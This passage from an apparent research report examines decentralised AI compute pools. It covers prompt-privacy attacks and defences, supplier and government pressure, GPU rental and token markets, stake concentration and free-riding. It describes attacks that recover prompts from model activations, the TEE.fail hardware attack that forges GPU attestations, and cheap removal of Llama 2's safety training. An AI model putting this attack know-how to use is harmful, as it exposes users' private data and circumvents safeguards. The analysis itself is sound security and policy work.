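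Qu and colleagues' attacker did much better against a user who kept 20 layers, probably because it had the whole model and could run the missing layers itself. The remote machine in the split-inference design lacks the weights of the user's layers. Everyone in a pool that serves an open model has the same access as Qu and colleagues' attacker. A user could retrain the local layers privately, but this may not help much. Qu and colleagues' attack still recovered 85% of tokens when the attacker had no access to small changes made throughout a 65-billion-weight model.

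### Secure hardware

Some data-centre chips can hide a prompt from the machine's owner. On an H100 in Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, data reaches the chip encrypted, the host computer cannot read the GPU's memory, and the chip signs a statement of its configuration. The user's software checks this statement before sending anything. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests and almost none for the largest models.

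Nvidia's gaming cards, including the RTX 5090, do not offer this mode, so requiring it would exclude most of the home computers a volunteer pool would rely on. Universities and small companies with H100s could use it.

The protection is also weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign security attestations, which let them make an unprotected Nvidia GPU appear secure. On AMD machines, they extracted keys belonging to software running inside a protected virtual machine. A cloud company can restrict physical access to its servers, but in a pool each node's owner has that access and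 may be the person the user wants to keep prompts from.

### Hiding who sent the prompt

*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a networking conference paper, describes a decentralised serving system that protects the sender's identity. The user's machine splits an encrypted prompt into pieces and sends them along different chains of other members' computers. The node that runs the model can rebuild the prompt once enough pieces arrive, but the identity of the sending machine is hidden from it. The answer also goes back through relays.

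Fang and colleagues report that these protections had very little effect on latency or throughput. Their prototype ran on cloud machines with artificial delays, not on home computers. The result is still plausible, because relays add a delay to each message rather than to each calculation. Three relays at 30 milliseconds each would delay the start of an answer by about a fifth of a second, counting both directions.

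Anonymity does little for the tenant, because the lease in the prompt includes their name and address. It is more useful for questions that are sensitive only if someone knows who asked, such as one about a disease's symptoms.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Fully homomorphic encryption would keep prompts private on any hardware. The user encrypts the prompt, the node runs the model on the encrypted data without decrypting it, and only the user can read the result.

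Running a model on encrypted prompts is slow. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B took 94.5 seconds to read 128 encrypted tokens on an H100. Without encryption, the same chip needs about 5 milliseconds just to move the weights from memory, so encryption slows reading by a factor of up to 20,000. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000. Reading the tenant's encrypted lease would take at least five hours on one H100.

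Generating an answer under encryption is harder than processing the prompt, because the server needs each new token for the next step but cannot decrypt it. Either the user stays online to decrypt every token, or the server selects tokens under encryption. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses the second method with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Processing the prompt took 77 minutes and each new token took 544 seconds on an H100, so a 500-token answer would take more than three days.

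Encrypted inference is improving quickly. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 366.4 seconds in September for a job that You and colleagues did in 94.5 seconds in November, although the two teams built their programs differently. Gaming cards also perform fairly well. Eight RTX 4090s in one machine took 35.5 seconds, compared with 25.3 seconds for eight H100s. But even the 4090s exchanged data about 2,000 times as fast as a 60-megabit home connection, so a pool could not spread one encrypted job across homes.

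Other methods divide each prompt into random-looking shares and give them to several servers, which compute the answer together. Fan and colleagues point out that these methods send large amounts of data back and forth and usually assume that the servers do not collude. A pool that lets strangers join under any number of names cannot guarantee that its servers won't collude.

For now, a user who needs to keep prompts private has to run a smaller model at home or choose nodes whose owners have something to lose by leaking them, such as a university under contract. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's exact words and should have the same data-protection duties. If regulators agree, every volunteer who runs a few layers of a model could take on legal obligations.

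### What a dispersed pool still depends on

A government, a company or a court might want to stop a pool. Spreading out the machines protects the pool from some kinds of pressure, but its members may all rely on the same suppliers.

| Dependence | What an opponent could do | What dispersion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Stop sales, or restrict chips through drivers | Hides the dependence. Existing cards keep working, but nearly all replacements come from a few firms |
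| Cloud landlords | Close accounts | Removes it only if members own their machines |
| Internet providers | Block or slow the pool's traffic | Removes it between countries, but one government can instruct every provider in its territory |
| Code and model repositories | Take down files | Removes it for weights that members have already saved, but not for updates |
| Payment systems | Freeze accounts | No issue for unpaid volunteers. Crypto-tokens hide it until owners need ordinary money |
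| Coordinating servers | Seize them, or sue their operator | Removes it only if the pool can work without them |
| Law | Fine or prosecute members | No country can reach everyone, but each member still answers to a local court |

Nodes that look independent can rely on the same hosting company. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner blocked machines that ran the Solana cryptocurrency network. About a fifth of the network's stake, the deposits that give operators their votes, went offline. Solana kept running, but a few such companies acting together could have stopped it.

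Chip makers can also target one kind of work on cards people have at home, and Nvidia has done so for ordinary commercial reasons. In February 2021 it announced that the RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed, because miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit.

### Napster's central index

Napster let people copy music from one another's computers, and at its height had tens of millions of users. The songs were stored on users' machines, but the company's servers held the index of who had which songs. Record companies sued, an American appeals court ruled against Napster in February 2001, and the service went offline that July. This stopped the sharing without anyone having to touch the users' computers, because those computers could not find each other without the index.

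Many of the pools in earlier sections have a central part that opponents could target. DESCHALL had its key server, and Prime Intellect's runs needed a central cluster for training. Petals spread its directory across the participants, which removed the obvious target.

Some of Napster's successors also worked without a central index and were much harder to close. The recording industry responded by suing more than 30,000 individual users in the United States from 2003 onwards. Dispersion had moved the legal risk from a company to people who lacked its legal resources. A pool's volunteers might face similar lawsuits, and many would leave as soon as they received a letter from a court.

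### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

In May 2021, China's government announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provinces closed mines over the following weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46% of the world's mining that April. The Bitcoin network's computing rate fell by about half between mid-May and early July, but it had returned to its old level by December.

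The network never stopped. Its software makes the guessing task easier when miners leave, so the remaining machines could keep nearly the normal pace. Many Chinese owners shipped their equipment abroad or sold it. The United States' share of mining rose from 17% in April to 35% by August, when Kazakhstan had 18% and Russia 11%.

China's recorded share of mining dropped to zero in July and returned to about a fifth in September. The Cambridge group thinks covert miners had probably been hiding their location. Its estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so how much mining actually moved is uncertain.

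The miners were still vulnerable to governments after they moved. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's authorities shut down the internet during protests, and the network lost more than a tenth of its computing power. The United States became the largest host, so a ban there would now do the most damage.

Recovery would be harder for an AI pool. Bitcoin miners were mostly businesses that could ship their machines elsewhere, and the reward for mining rose for everyone who kept mining. A volunteer with a gaming PC in a country that bans the pool will stop contributing.

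The damage would also depend on how the pool runs its models. If every node holds a whole model, losing half the nodes halves the output. If the model is split, some layers may disappear altogether. Suppose a pool runs Kimi K3 with one of its 93 layers on each node, keeps r copies of every layer, and loses half its nodes at random. The chance that at least one copy of every layer survives is

(1 − 0.5ʳ)⁹³

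With five copies this is only 5%, and with ten it is 91%. The surviving nodes can replace lost layers, as they did in Petals. Downloading a 17-gigabyte layer takes about 23 minutes at 100 megabits per second, provided someone still offers the file. A ban would remove nodes by country rather than at random, so a pool with copies of each layer in several countries would be safer than these figures suggest. A pool with every copy in one country would lose them all if that country imposed the ban.

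### Controls on the chips themselves

Governments can also regulate the hardware. American export rules already restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China, and since late 2023 they have covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would add checks on where exported chips are. A House committee passed a version in March. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists it as one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

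Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or signals from the chips that reveal their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

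The bill is about smuggling, and the quoted text would not cover someone in Ohio who bought a card in a local shop. It could cover small holders abroad if their cards count as covered products. Inspectors can't visit thousands of homes, so location signals seem the most likely way to check where those cards are. Such a signal does not reveal what a chip is computing, and the quoted text does not require a way to switch the chip off. But a pool that relied on keeping its machines' locations secret would lose that protection.

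### A pool that nobody can stop

The features that would protect a pool from an unjust government would also protect it from a just one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a company hosting its own model can watch for abuse, cut off a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model, but can do none of this to a copy on someone else's disk. They cite work that removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. They would keep small models open but allow only vetted organisations to use the most capable ones, with records of who did what.

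Most of their case is against publishing the weights, and a pool doesn't affect that decision because the developer has already made it. But a pool does add compute. Ord argues that published weights become less dangerous when good answers need a lot of inference, which depends on the people who would misuse them being short of chips. A pool that serves anyone would let a fraud gang or a would-be weapon maker use a large model that their own computers can't run.

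Criminals can already use stolen cloud accounts or run small models at home, and today's pools would suit them poorly because strangers in the pool can read their prompts. That safeguard disappears if the privacy methods succeed. Members could no longer recognize and refuse harmful jobs, because they would be processing encrypted numbers for an unknown sender and couldn't tell whether they were helping to draft a lease or plan an attack.

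Supporters of a counterweight can reply that a large owner may misuse the same model with nobody outside to stop it, and that any switch for closing the pool would be the first thing such an owner tried to control. This is a good argument against giving one authority the switch, but it does not help if a model turns out to be dangerous in anyone's hands. Each member could then stop running the model, but the pool could not make the others stop, and they would still have the files.

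## Do markets that pay GPU owners deliver usable capacity?

Volunteers have little reason to keep a graphics card running for strangers if it becomes expensive or inconvenient. GPU marketplaces pay owners to do it. Ordinary rental platforms charge customers in dollars and pass most of the money to owners. Token networks keep their accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and pay owners in crypto-tokens. Many also require a deposit.

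### One job on a rental platform

Suppose the property company wants a small model to read its 100,000 leases. On Vast.ai, a large rental platform, owners list their machines at an hourly price. The company picks ten RTX 5090s, loads the model onto them and starts sending leases. Vast.ai bills the company for the time, takes a commission and credits the owners.

Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, recorded a median price of $1.20 an hour for an RTX 5090 on 31 May 2026. At the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured with slightly longer prompts, ten cards would write a 512-token answer for every lease in about 15 hours, at a total cost of roughly $180.

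If an owner takes a card back, the company loses only the few leases in progress and can send them to another machine. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If a gaming PC drops out every ten hours on average, a 38-minute task has a 6% chance of losing its machine before it finishes.

Other platforms choose the machine for the customer. Darkbloom, run by the company Eigen Labs, sells inference by the token on a network of idle Macs. According to Darkbloom, a central coordinator sends each prompt to a suitable Mac and credits the Mac's owner, who can withdraw the money to a bank account.

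### One job on a token network

On Akash, a customer describes the computers needed, owners bid for the job, and the network pays the winner from the customer's deposit as the work proceeds. Akash also uses a crypto-token, AKT, to encourage owners to add machines, according to *Are you a DePIN?* (2025). *SoK* (2024) describes io.net as another marketplace for GPU rental. Apart from their crypto-tokens, both networks resemble ordinary rental.

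Bittensor separates what customers pay from what GPU owners earn. Each of its "subnets" is a market for one kind of AI work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. One subnet, Chutes, sells inference on open models. Customers send it prompts and pay by subscription or by the token. GPU owners, called "miners", run the models, and "validators" score the miners' work.

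*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how the network turns those scores into payments. Every 360 blocks of the ledger, or about 72 minutes, software combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake (crypto-tokens they or their backers have deposited) and trimming scores that are far from the majority's. It then pays out newly created TAO, Bittensor's crypto-token, giving 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

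Miners' rewards fall when investors leave a subnet, even if customers are happy with the service. Since November 2025, each subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much staked money flows in or out, according to TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* reports that in April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards. Miners tend to sell their rewards, and those sales count as outflows.

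### A network that paid for useless work

Backers of Pearl, a blockchain that launched in March 2026, said miners would run AI models while securing its ledger. Miners earn crypto-tokens by multiplying large grids of numbers, which is also the main operation in a language model. Pearl's software checks that the multiplication is correct but not that the numbers came from a model, so the network can reward miners who aren't running one.

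Basu wrote a program that multiplied random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. The most popular mining program also seemed to contain no inference code. It used less than 4 gigabytes of GPU memory and read that memory relatively little, whereas a model must constantly read its weights to generate text.

Basu estimates that Pearl's miners had the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards and did no useful AI work with it. Basu extrapolated the lack of useful work from one program and a pool with about a fifth of the network's power. But miners had a clear reason to skip inference, which Basu estimates would have slowed their mining by 10% to 30%.

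### How much hardware is available, and how much is working

Most supply figures come from companies or their promoters, and they often don't show how much of the hardware has paying work. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that Salad, which pays gamers to use their PCs, lists more than 60,000 active GPUs a day. That would be about 20,000 H100 equivalents if every card were an RTX 4090, and under 4,000 if all were RTX 4060s. Salad's capacity is therefore at most about 1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

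Basu's figures for Vast.ai are more useful because they include the share of machines rented. Customers were renting about 57% of its roughly 2,000 budget machines before Pearl, and about 94% after miners arrived. The higher use was good for owners but left few of these machines for anyone else.

Token networks used to be much smaller. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) found that Akash offered 85 A100s, while one mid-sized AI company might have owned 5,400.

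Chutes has since shown that a token network can handle large volumes. It served about 160 billion tokens on its busiest day, according to TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, which summarises an update by a Chutes developer. That is about a fifth of the 776 billion input and output tokens DeepSeek's service processed in one day in early 2025.

Chutes seems to have used far more hardware per token than DeepSeek. TAO Daily's *Why Chutes?*, a promotional review, says Chutes had more than 10,000 GPU nodes running at 20% to 30% of capacity. By those figures, each node handled about 16 million tokens a day, compared with 428 million for each of DeepSeek's GPUs. Idle time explains a factor of three to five in that gap. Much of the rest may come from weaker cards, different models and smaller batches.

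Much of the volume also earned Chutes little or nothing. In Agar (2026), *From Volume to Value*, the company says it cut about 20 billion tokens a day from a sponsored free service, 10 billion from free accounts, and 10 billion from a private model that cost nine times what it earned. Its volume fell by 45% in six weeks, but its revenue fell by only a quarter.

New TAO covered much of the cost. The analysis firm Pine Analytics put Chutes' income from customers at $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, against about $60 million in new TAO, according to Own Your Mind. Chutes' own figure, reported in TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes’ NS*, is $1.3 million in 90 days. That is about $5.3 million a year. Even at that rate, the miners' 41% of the new TAO would be worth nearly five times what customers paid, so investors who bought TAO were in effect paying for most of the inference.

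Chutes's revenue reached a record 34 cents per million tokens in July, according to Chutes (2026), up from about 10 cents in February.

### Prices compared with large clouds

The cheapest offers on Vast.ai are far below the typical ones. The table gives hourly prices per GPU on 31 May 2026.

| GPU | Cheapest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 | $0.34 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.40 | $0.94 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
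| A100 | $0.67 | $1.14 |
| H100 | $1.47 | $4.18 |

*Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* reports that Amazon's cloud raised its price for eight H200s by 15% to $39.80 an hour, or about $4.98 each. A customer who paid the median price on Vast.ai saved only 16% and got an H100, which has less memory than an H200. Basu found just ten H100 offers, so a small group of customers could have taken all the cheap ones.

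Advertised savings often compare different products. Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026) compares Salad's price of about $0.99 per GPU-hour with $3 to $7 at large clouds, but Salad rents out gaming cards. The saving is real for separate jobs like the leases, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that slow network links can make other jobs take much longer.

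### What an owner earns after electricity

An owner's average daily profit, before commission and wear, is

24 × share of time rented × (hourly price − kilowatts × electricity price)

The next table applies this to Basu's figures for Vast.ai before and after Pearl's launch. It assumes the whole computer draws 0.3 kilowatts with an RTX 3070, 0.45 with an RTX 3090 and 0.6 with an RTX 4090.

| Card and period | Hourly price | Share of time rented | Daily profit at 12 cents per kWh | Daily profit at 40 cents per kWh |
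|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070, before | $0.05 | 56% | $0.19 | −$0.94 |
| RTX 3070, after | $0.09 | 92% | $1.19 | −$0.66 |
| RTX 3090, before | $0.15 | 60% | $1.38 | −$0.43 |
| RTX 3090, after | $0.20 | 97% | $3.40 | $0.47 |
| RTX 4090, before | $0.34 | 64% | $4.12 | $1.54 |
| RTX 4090, after | $0.51 | 97% | $10.20 | $6.29 |

An owner with a good GPU and cheap electricity could make worthwhile money in the spring of 2026. An owner in Germany with an RTX 3070 would have lost money on every hour of work, except when the heat was useful.

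Two start-ups want to recruit more gamers. Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, was preparing to launch in September 2026, and Evolving Edge, in Texas, was running an open trial. Tom's Hardware described the pay as close to minimum wage, but Europa Press' *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026) reports that Far Labs estimates $4.41 a month, up to 233% above the cost of electricity. At that margin, the electricity would cost about $1.32, enough to run a 0.4-kilowatt PC for 28 hours a month at American prices. Far Labs therefore either expects each PC to do very little work or has made an inconsistent estimate.

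Neither company has yet proved its costs or speeds at scale. Far Labs plans to split models across several machines, but doing this over home connections wastes most of a card's speed. Evolving Edge's chief executive says its network could lose 100 of 250,000 nodes and keep running, but that is only 0.04% of them, and many more could leave on an evening when their owners want to play games.

Mac owners who rent out their machines through Darkbloom have already seen their income fall. Darkbloom pays a base reward of $10 to $40 a month for keeping a Mac with at least 24 gigabytes of memory online, plus payment for work done (*Earnings Calculator*). By October 2026, earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day, according to *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* (Morales, 2026). Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, explained that data centres had raised their output per Nvidia cluster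 about twentyfold in a year and that "the market caught up to our price".

Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, at 7 cents per million output tokens. A Mac generating 100 tokens a second nonstop would earn about 60 cents a day from output. Demand was also low in the spring. By late May, Darkbloom had served a little over 600 million tokens and had peaked at 250 providers, according to company figures that Bankless quotes. At 75 cents per million, the highest price on Darkbloom's current list, those tokens would have earned about $450 in total.

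Owners who rent out a card by the hour don't bear the same risk, because the customer pays the same rent no matter what tokens are worth. They are instead exposed to changes in GPU rents, which rose in early 2026.

### Who owns the machines

Salad draws on home computers. Many of its gamers first joined to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Salad moved them to AI work when Ethereum stopped using miners. Companies also offer spare machines on Vast.ai. In the forum thread *Show HN*, one commenter described a business that rented out unused time on more than 40 data-centre GPUs but wanted an easier way to switch them between its own jobs and its customers' jobs.

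Large operations run gaming cards too, not only individual gamers. Basu examined the 15 largest miners in the Pearl pool, who had 8,012 machines between them, an average of more than 500 each. About 96% of the machines ran at speeds typical of gaming cards, although some may have been A100s. The miners may have owned the cards or rented them.

The miners behind Chutes used data-centre and workstation cards such as H200s, L40s and A6000s. Large models need that kind of hardware, so a marketplace that serves these models will tend to depend on professional suppliers.

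A machine in a home may also belong to a company. SPAN, for example, plans to install units with 16 Nvidia GPUs at people's houses. Each unit could run a fairly large model without splitting it between homes. In Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, energy researcher Jonathan Koomey questions whether the benefits outweigh a large data centre's economies of scale. Even if they do, a company that installs its chips in thousands of homes still controls them.

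### Who controls a token network

Bittensor's hardware is dispersed, but Lui and Sun found that its voting power was highly concentrated. They studied 121,567 wallets, or accounts, on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

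The concentration affected who got paid. Miners' rewards correlated with stake at 0.5 to 0.8 but with performance scores at only 0.1 to 0.3 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). Validators' rewards correlated with stake at 0.80 to 0.95. A newcomer with excellent hardware but little money was therefore at a disadvantage.

Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end immediately before Bittensor changed its rules in February 2025. One person can own many wallets, so control may be more concentrated than the figures show. But a large validator's stake may include deposits from thousands of supporters, who can move their money if they dislike its decisions. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

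Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, which would force an attacker to recruit more wallets. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake among several wallets (a Sybil attack).

A concentrated actor could also buy influence. In March 2026, the crypto-tokens of all 128 subnets were together worth about $1.4 billion, an average of $11 million per subnet. Half of an average subnet's supply would have cost around $5.5 million at that price, though buying that much would push the price up. Token networks can bring in many small GPU owners, but whether they spread power also depends on who decides which work earns a reward.

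### WWW.Serve: a market among providers

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, designed WWW.Serve for organisations that already run their own models. A university in Europe could lend its GPUs to one in California overnight, then borrow capacity during the European working day. Providers choose their hardware, software and models, and can leave at any time.

A provider earns credits by answering other members' requests and spends them to send its own requests to others. Each provider stakes some of its credits, and the network picks a provider for each request at random, with probability proportional to stake. The chosen provider can refuse, and the request then goes to another provider. Members keep a shared ledger of credits and regularly tell one another which nodes are online.

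To discourage poor answers, the network sends a small share of requests to two providers. Other members judge which answer is better, the loser forfeits part of its stake, and the winner and judges earn credits. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, low-quality providers gradually lose their share of the work. A pool that promises a particular model would still need the checks described earlier.

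In experiments, WWW.Serve met response-time targets up to 1.5 times as often and cut latency by up to 27.6%. It performed nearly as well as a central scheduler, and sometimes better. The results suggest that providers can share work efficiently without a central operator, but they don't show how many providers would join.

Stake could cause the same trouble as in Bittensor. If three judges decide each contest and one owner has 30% of the stake, that owner controls at least two of the judges in about 22% of contests. As long as members can earn credits only by doing work, a rich outsider can't buy this influence. Wang and colleagues suggest linking credits to real currency so that providers can make money, which would remove that protection.

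### When a richer customer wants the same GPUs

Rented capacity usually goes to whoever pays most, which may be the concentrated owner the pool is meant to counter. Anthropic, for example, already rents huge numbers of chips from xAI, a rival developer.

Pearl gives the clearest example of customers losing out. Rental prices for budget GPUs on Vast.ai rose 38% after Pearl's miners arrived, while prices for data-centre GPUs, which the miners used less, rose about 15%. Basu subtracts the 15% as the general increase and attributes the other 23 percentage points to Pearl. This assumes that both prices would otherwise have risen at the same rate, which nobody can confirm. Basu also describes an owner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI inference service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day.

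Chutes had a similar problem. At its peak, it could get H200s for about 77 cents an hour by paying miners in TAO. As GPUs became scarce and rents rose, its stock of GPUs shrank by about two-thirds between December 2025 and May 2026.

A large laboratory could easily afford to outbid a home pool. Basu values 320,000 RTX 3090s at about $1.5 million a day, or roughly $140 million a quarter. Anthropic spent about 70 times that on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It would probably prefer data-centre chips to gaming cards, but smaller customers outbid for those chips might then rent gaming cards and drive up their price.

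One argument for markets is that payment attracts far more hardware than goodwill does. Prime Intellect's second data project gathered 1,253 GPUs, while Pearl attracted the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s (about 46,000 H100e by peak rating) within about three months of launch. Pearl's miners did useless work, but a network that paid only for checked inference might attract many of the same machines. Higher prices also encourage more owners to offer their cards, although they can't quickly increase the supply of data-centre chips.

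A group can protect itself from sudden price rises by reserving capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks contracts from one month to five years. Such a contract saves money if

share of hours used > contract price ÷ average price without a contract

The price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz. Locking in the March price would have been cheaper than renting only when needed at the later price for anyone who used the chip more than 47% of the time.

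Reservations require money and confidence about future demand. At $2.31 an hour each, a thousand B200s would cost about $20 million a year and provide roughly 0.13% of the H100e OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis reports that one-year H100 contract prices rose 40% from their October 2025 low, so a group that waited paid more. But the price of AI output fell sharply later in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley sees a risk to up to $300 billion of bonds for building smaller AI clouds if token prices don't hold up.

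By December, brokers were saying that some AI start-ups had reserved too many servers and were quietly trying to rent them out, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A pool with cash could take over some of those contracts and so have a guaranteed supply the next time demand for GPUs surged.

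## Why would members contribute to a shared pool and not free-ride?

Members who lend each other their own machines need much less cash than a pool that rents GPUs, but each member has to decide whether lending is worthwhile. Suppose a pool has 100 members, and giving one GPU-hour costs a member $0.40 in electricity and wear but is worth $1 to the group. If the members share that benefit equally, the giver gets back one cent, for a net loss of 39 cents.

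Free-riding means using a shared resource while contributing less than one's share. If all 100 members give an hour, each pays 40 cents and receives $1 of benefit, a net gain of 60 cents. But a member who gives nothing while the other 99 contribute gains 99 cents. Whatever the others do, keeping the hour leaves a member 39 cents better off. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and all miss the 60-cent gain.

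The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a collective good as one that a group can't feasibly withhold from any member once someone in the group has it. In Olson's theory, members weigh everything they give up by contributing against only their own share of the benefit, so larger groups fall further short of providing the optimal amount of the good. In the example, giving an hour is worthwhile only if the giver receives at least 40% of the benefit, so two members with equal shares would both contribute, but three would not.

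A pool of 100 could still get some compute if one member, perhaps a university, received 45% of the benefit. The university would gain 5 cents on every hour of compute it contributed, and the other 99 could use the results without contributing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson argues that members of a large group have reason to free-ride even if they know the group would fail if everyone did, because nobody notices one missing contribution and so it doesn't change what the others do. Even states, which can appeal to patriotism, rely on taxes. He concludes that large groups need either coercion or a separate reward for those who contribute. The DES volunteers are a partial counterexample. The winner's $4,000 came to about 30 cents for each machine active on DESCHALL's busiest day, so most people must have joined for the interest, the rivalry or the cause.

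### What a pool can withhold from free-riders

A pool can refuse to run a free-rider's requests, so its GPU-hours are a club good, which a group shares among its members but can deny to outsiders. The term comes from James Buchanan's work on clubs. Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) quotes his 1965 observation that few if any goods are collective in the extreme sense.

If members can take out only as many hours as they put in, a member who lends an hour pays 40 cents and gets back a whole hour instead of a hundredth of one. But an hour on their own card would also have cost 40 cents, so the exchange helps only if the borrowed hour is worth more than the lent one. AI Horde's *Kudos*, a guide to a volunteer service that generates text and images, lists ways this can happen. Members can lend a card while it is idle and borrow others when they are busy. They can earn credit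 with a weak card and spend it on a model that needs a stronger one, or have many machines make a batch of 50 images at once.

GPU-hours are also rivalrous, meaning an hour one member uses is unavailable to the others. If access is free, a member may spend an hour on a job worth 5 cents while someone else waits to run a job worth $1. Batching reduces this conflict because a node with room in its batch can take another request with almost no extra GPU time, but the conflict becomes serious when the batches are full.

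Crowding therefore limits the size of a club. Suppose a group rents a server with eight H100s for about $33 an hour, and each member's jobs occupy it for 2% of the time. Jobs arrive at random and run one at a time. With 25 members, each pays about $1.34 an hour, and the average wait is as long as one job. With 40 members, each pays 84 cents and waits four job lengths on average. With 48, the price falls to 70 cents but the average wait rises to 24 job lengths. Olson notes that members will welcome a newcomer only if the newcomer's dues cover what the members lose.

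If a pool keeps a concentrated owner in check, people who never joined benefit as much as those who did. Olson observed that the most powerful lobbying organisations got their money and members for reasons other than their lobbying. A pool could likewise attract members with a useful everyday service and keep the owner in check as a by-product.

Even when people want to join a pool, they may contribute too little compute, use too much at peak times, or leave when their machines are most needed.

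### How little people gave to Gnutella and Petals

Gnutella was a file-sharing network that had no central index and did not require users to share. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded the network's messages for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000. Of the 33,335 computers in their main sample, 66% shared no files, and the top 1% offered 37% of all the files. Many of the shared files were also of little use. Among computers that did share, 63% never answered a search during the study, while the top 1% gave nearly half of all the answers.

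Adar and Huberman could not see who was downloading, so some people who shared nothing may also have downloaded very little. They also pointed out that relying on a few heavy contributors was risky, because record companies could cripple the network by suing them. A pool of 10,000 nodes with the same pattern would lose half its output if its 100 largest contributors left.

*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) found that Gnutella's performance was getting worse, but *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* used mathematical models to argue that such networks can work well despite a lot of free-riding. That is plausible for music, because downloading a file doesn't use it up and the downloader may become another source for it. A free-rider on an inference pool uses GPU time without adding anything for the next user.

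Lending a GPU also costs much more than sharing a song. Petals, the system that split large models across volunteers' machines, let people use its public network without contributing. The project says it relies on people sharing their GPUs, and users have remarked that its list of donors was short. Folding@home volunteers knew they were helping medical research, whereas a Petals donor might be helping a stranger use a chatbot.

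### BitTorrent's direct exchange

BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and people downloading the same file send each other the pieces they have. The usual program uploads to the few partners that have recently sent it data fastest, and it reviews that choice every ten seconds. It also uploads to one partner chosen at random, so newcomers with no pieces to offer can get started.

Free-riders can exploit the random turns by connecting to far more partners than usual. In 2006, researchers at ETH Zurich released BitThief, a program that downloaded whole files without uploading anything. A year later, a University of Washington team released BitTyrant, which uploaded just enough to each partner to keep the exchange going. On a connection with 1 megabit per second of upload capacity, its downloads were typically 70% faster. The team concluded that BitTorrent worked well mainly because a few fast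 users gave more than they had to and most people never changed their software.

Direct exchange works for file sharing because two people downloading the same film want something from each other at the same time. It is harder with inference because members may need compute at different times. If a university needs GPUs at noon and its partner needs them at midnight, they can trade only if someone keeps a record of how much each has used.

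### Credit for status and credit for priority

BOINC, the volunteer computing software, keeps such an account, but nobody can spend the credits. A computer that does a billion calculations per second earns 200 credits a day, and projects publish rankings of people and teams. This suits volunteers who want recognition and have no use for the computing themselves. However, it also rewards anything that raises the score. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) notes that some contributors to SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, returned fake results to climb the rankings.

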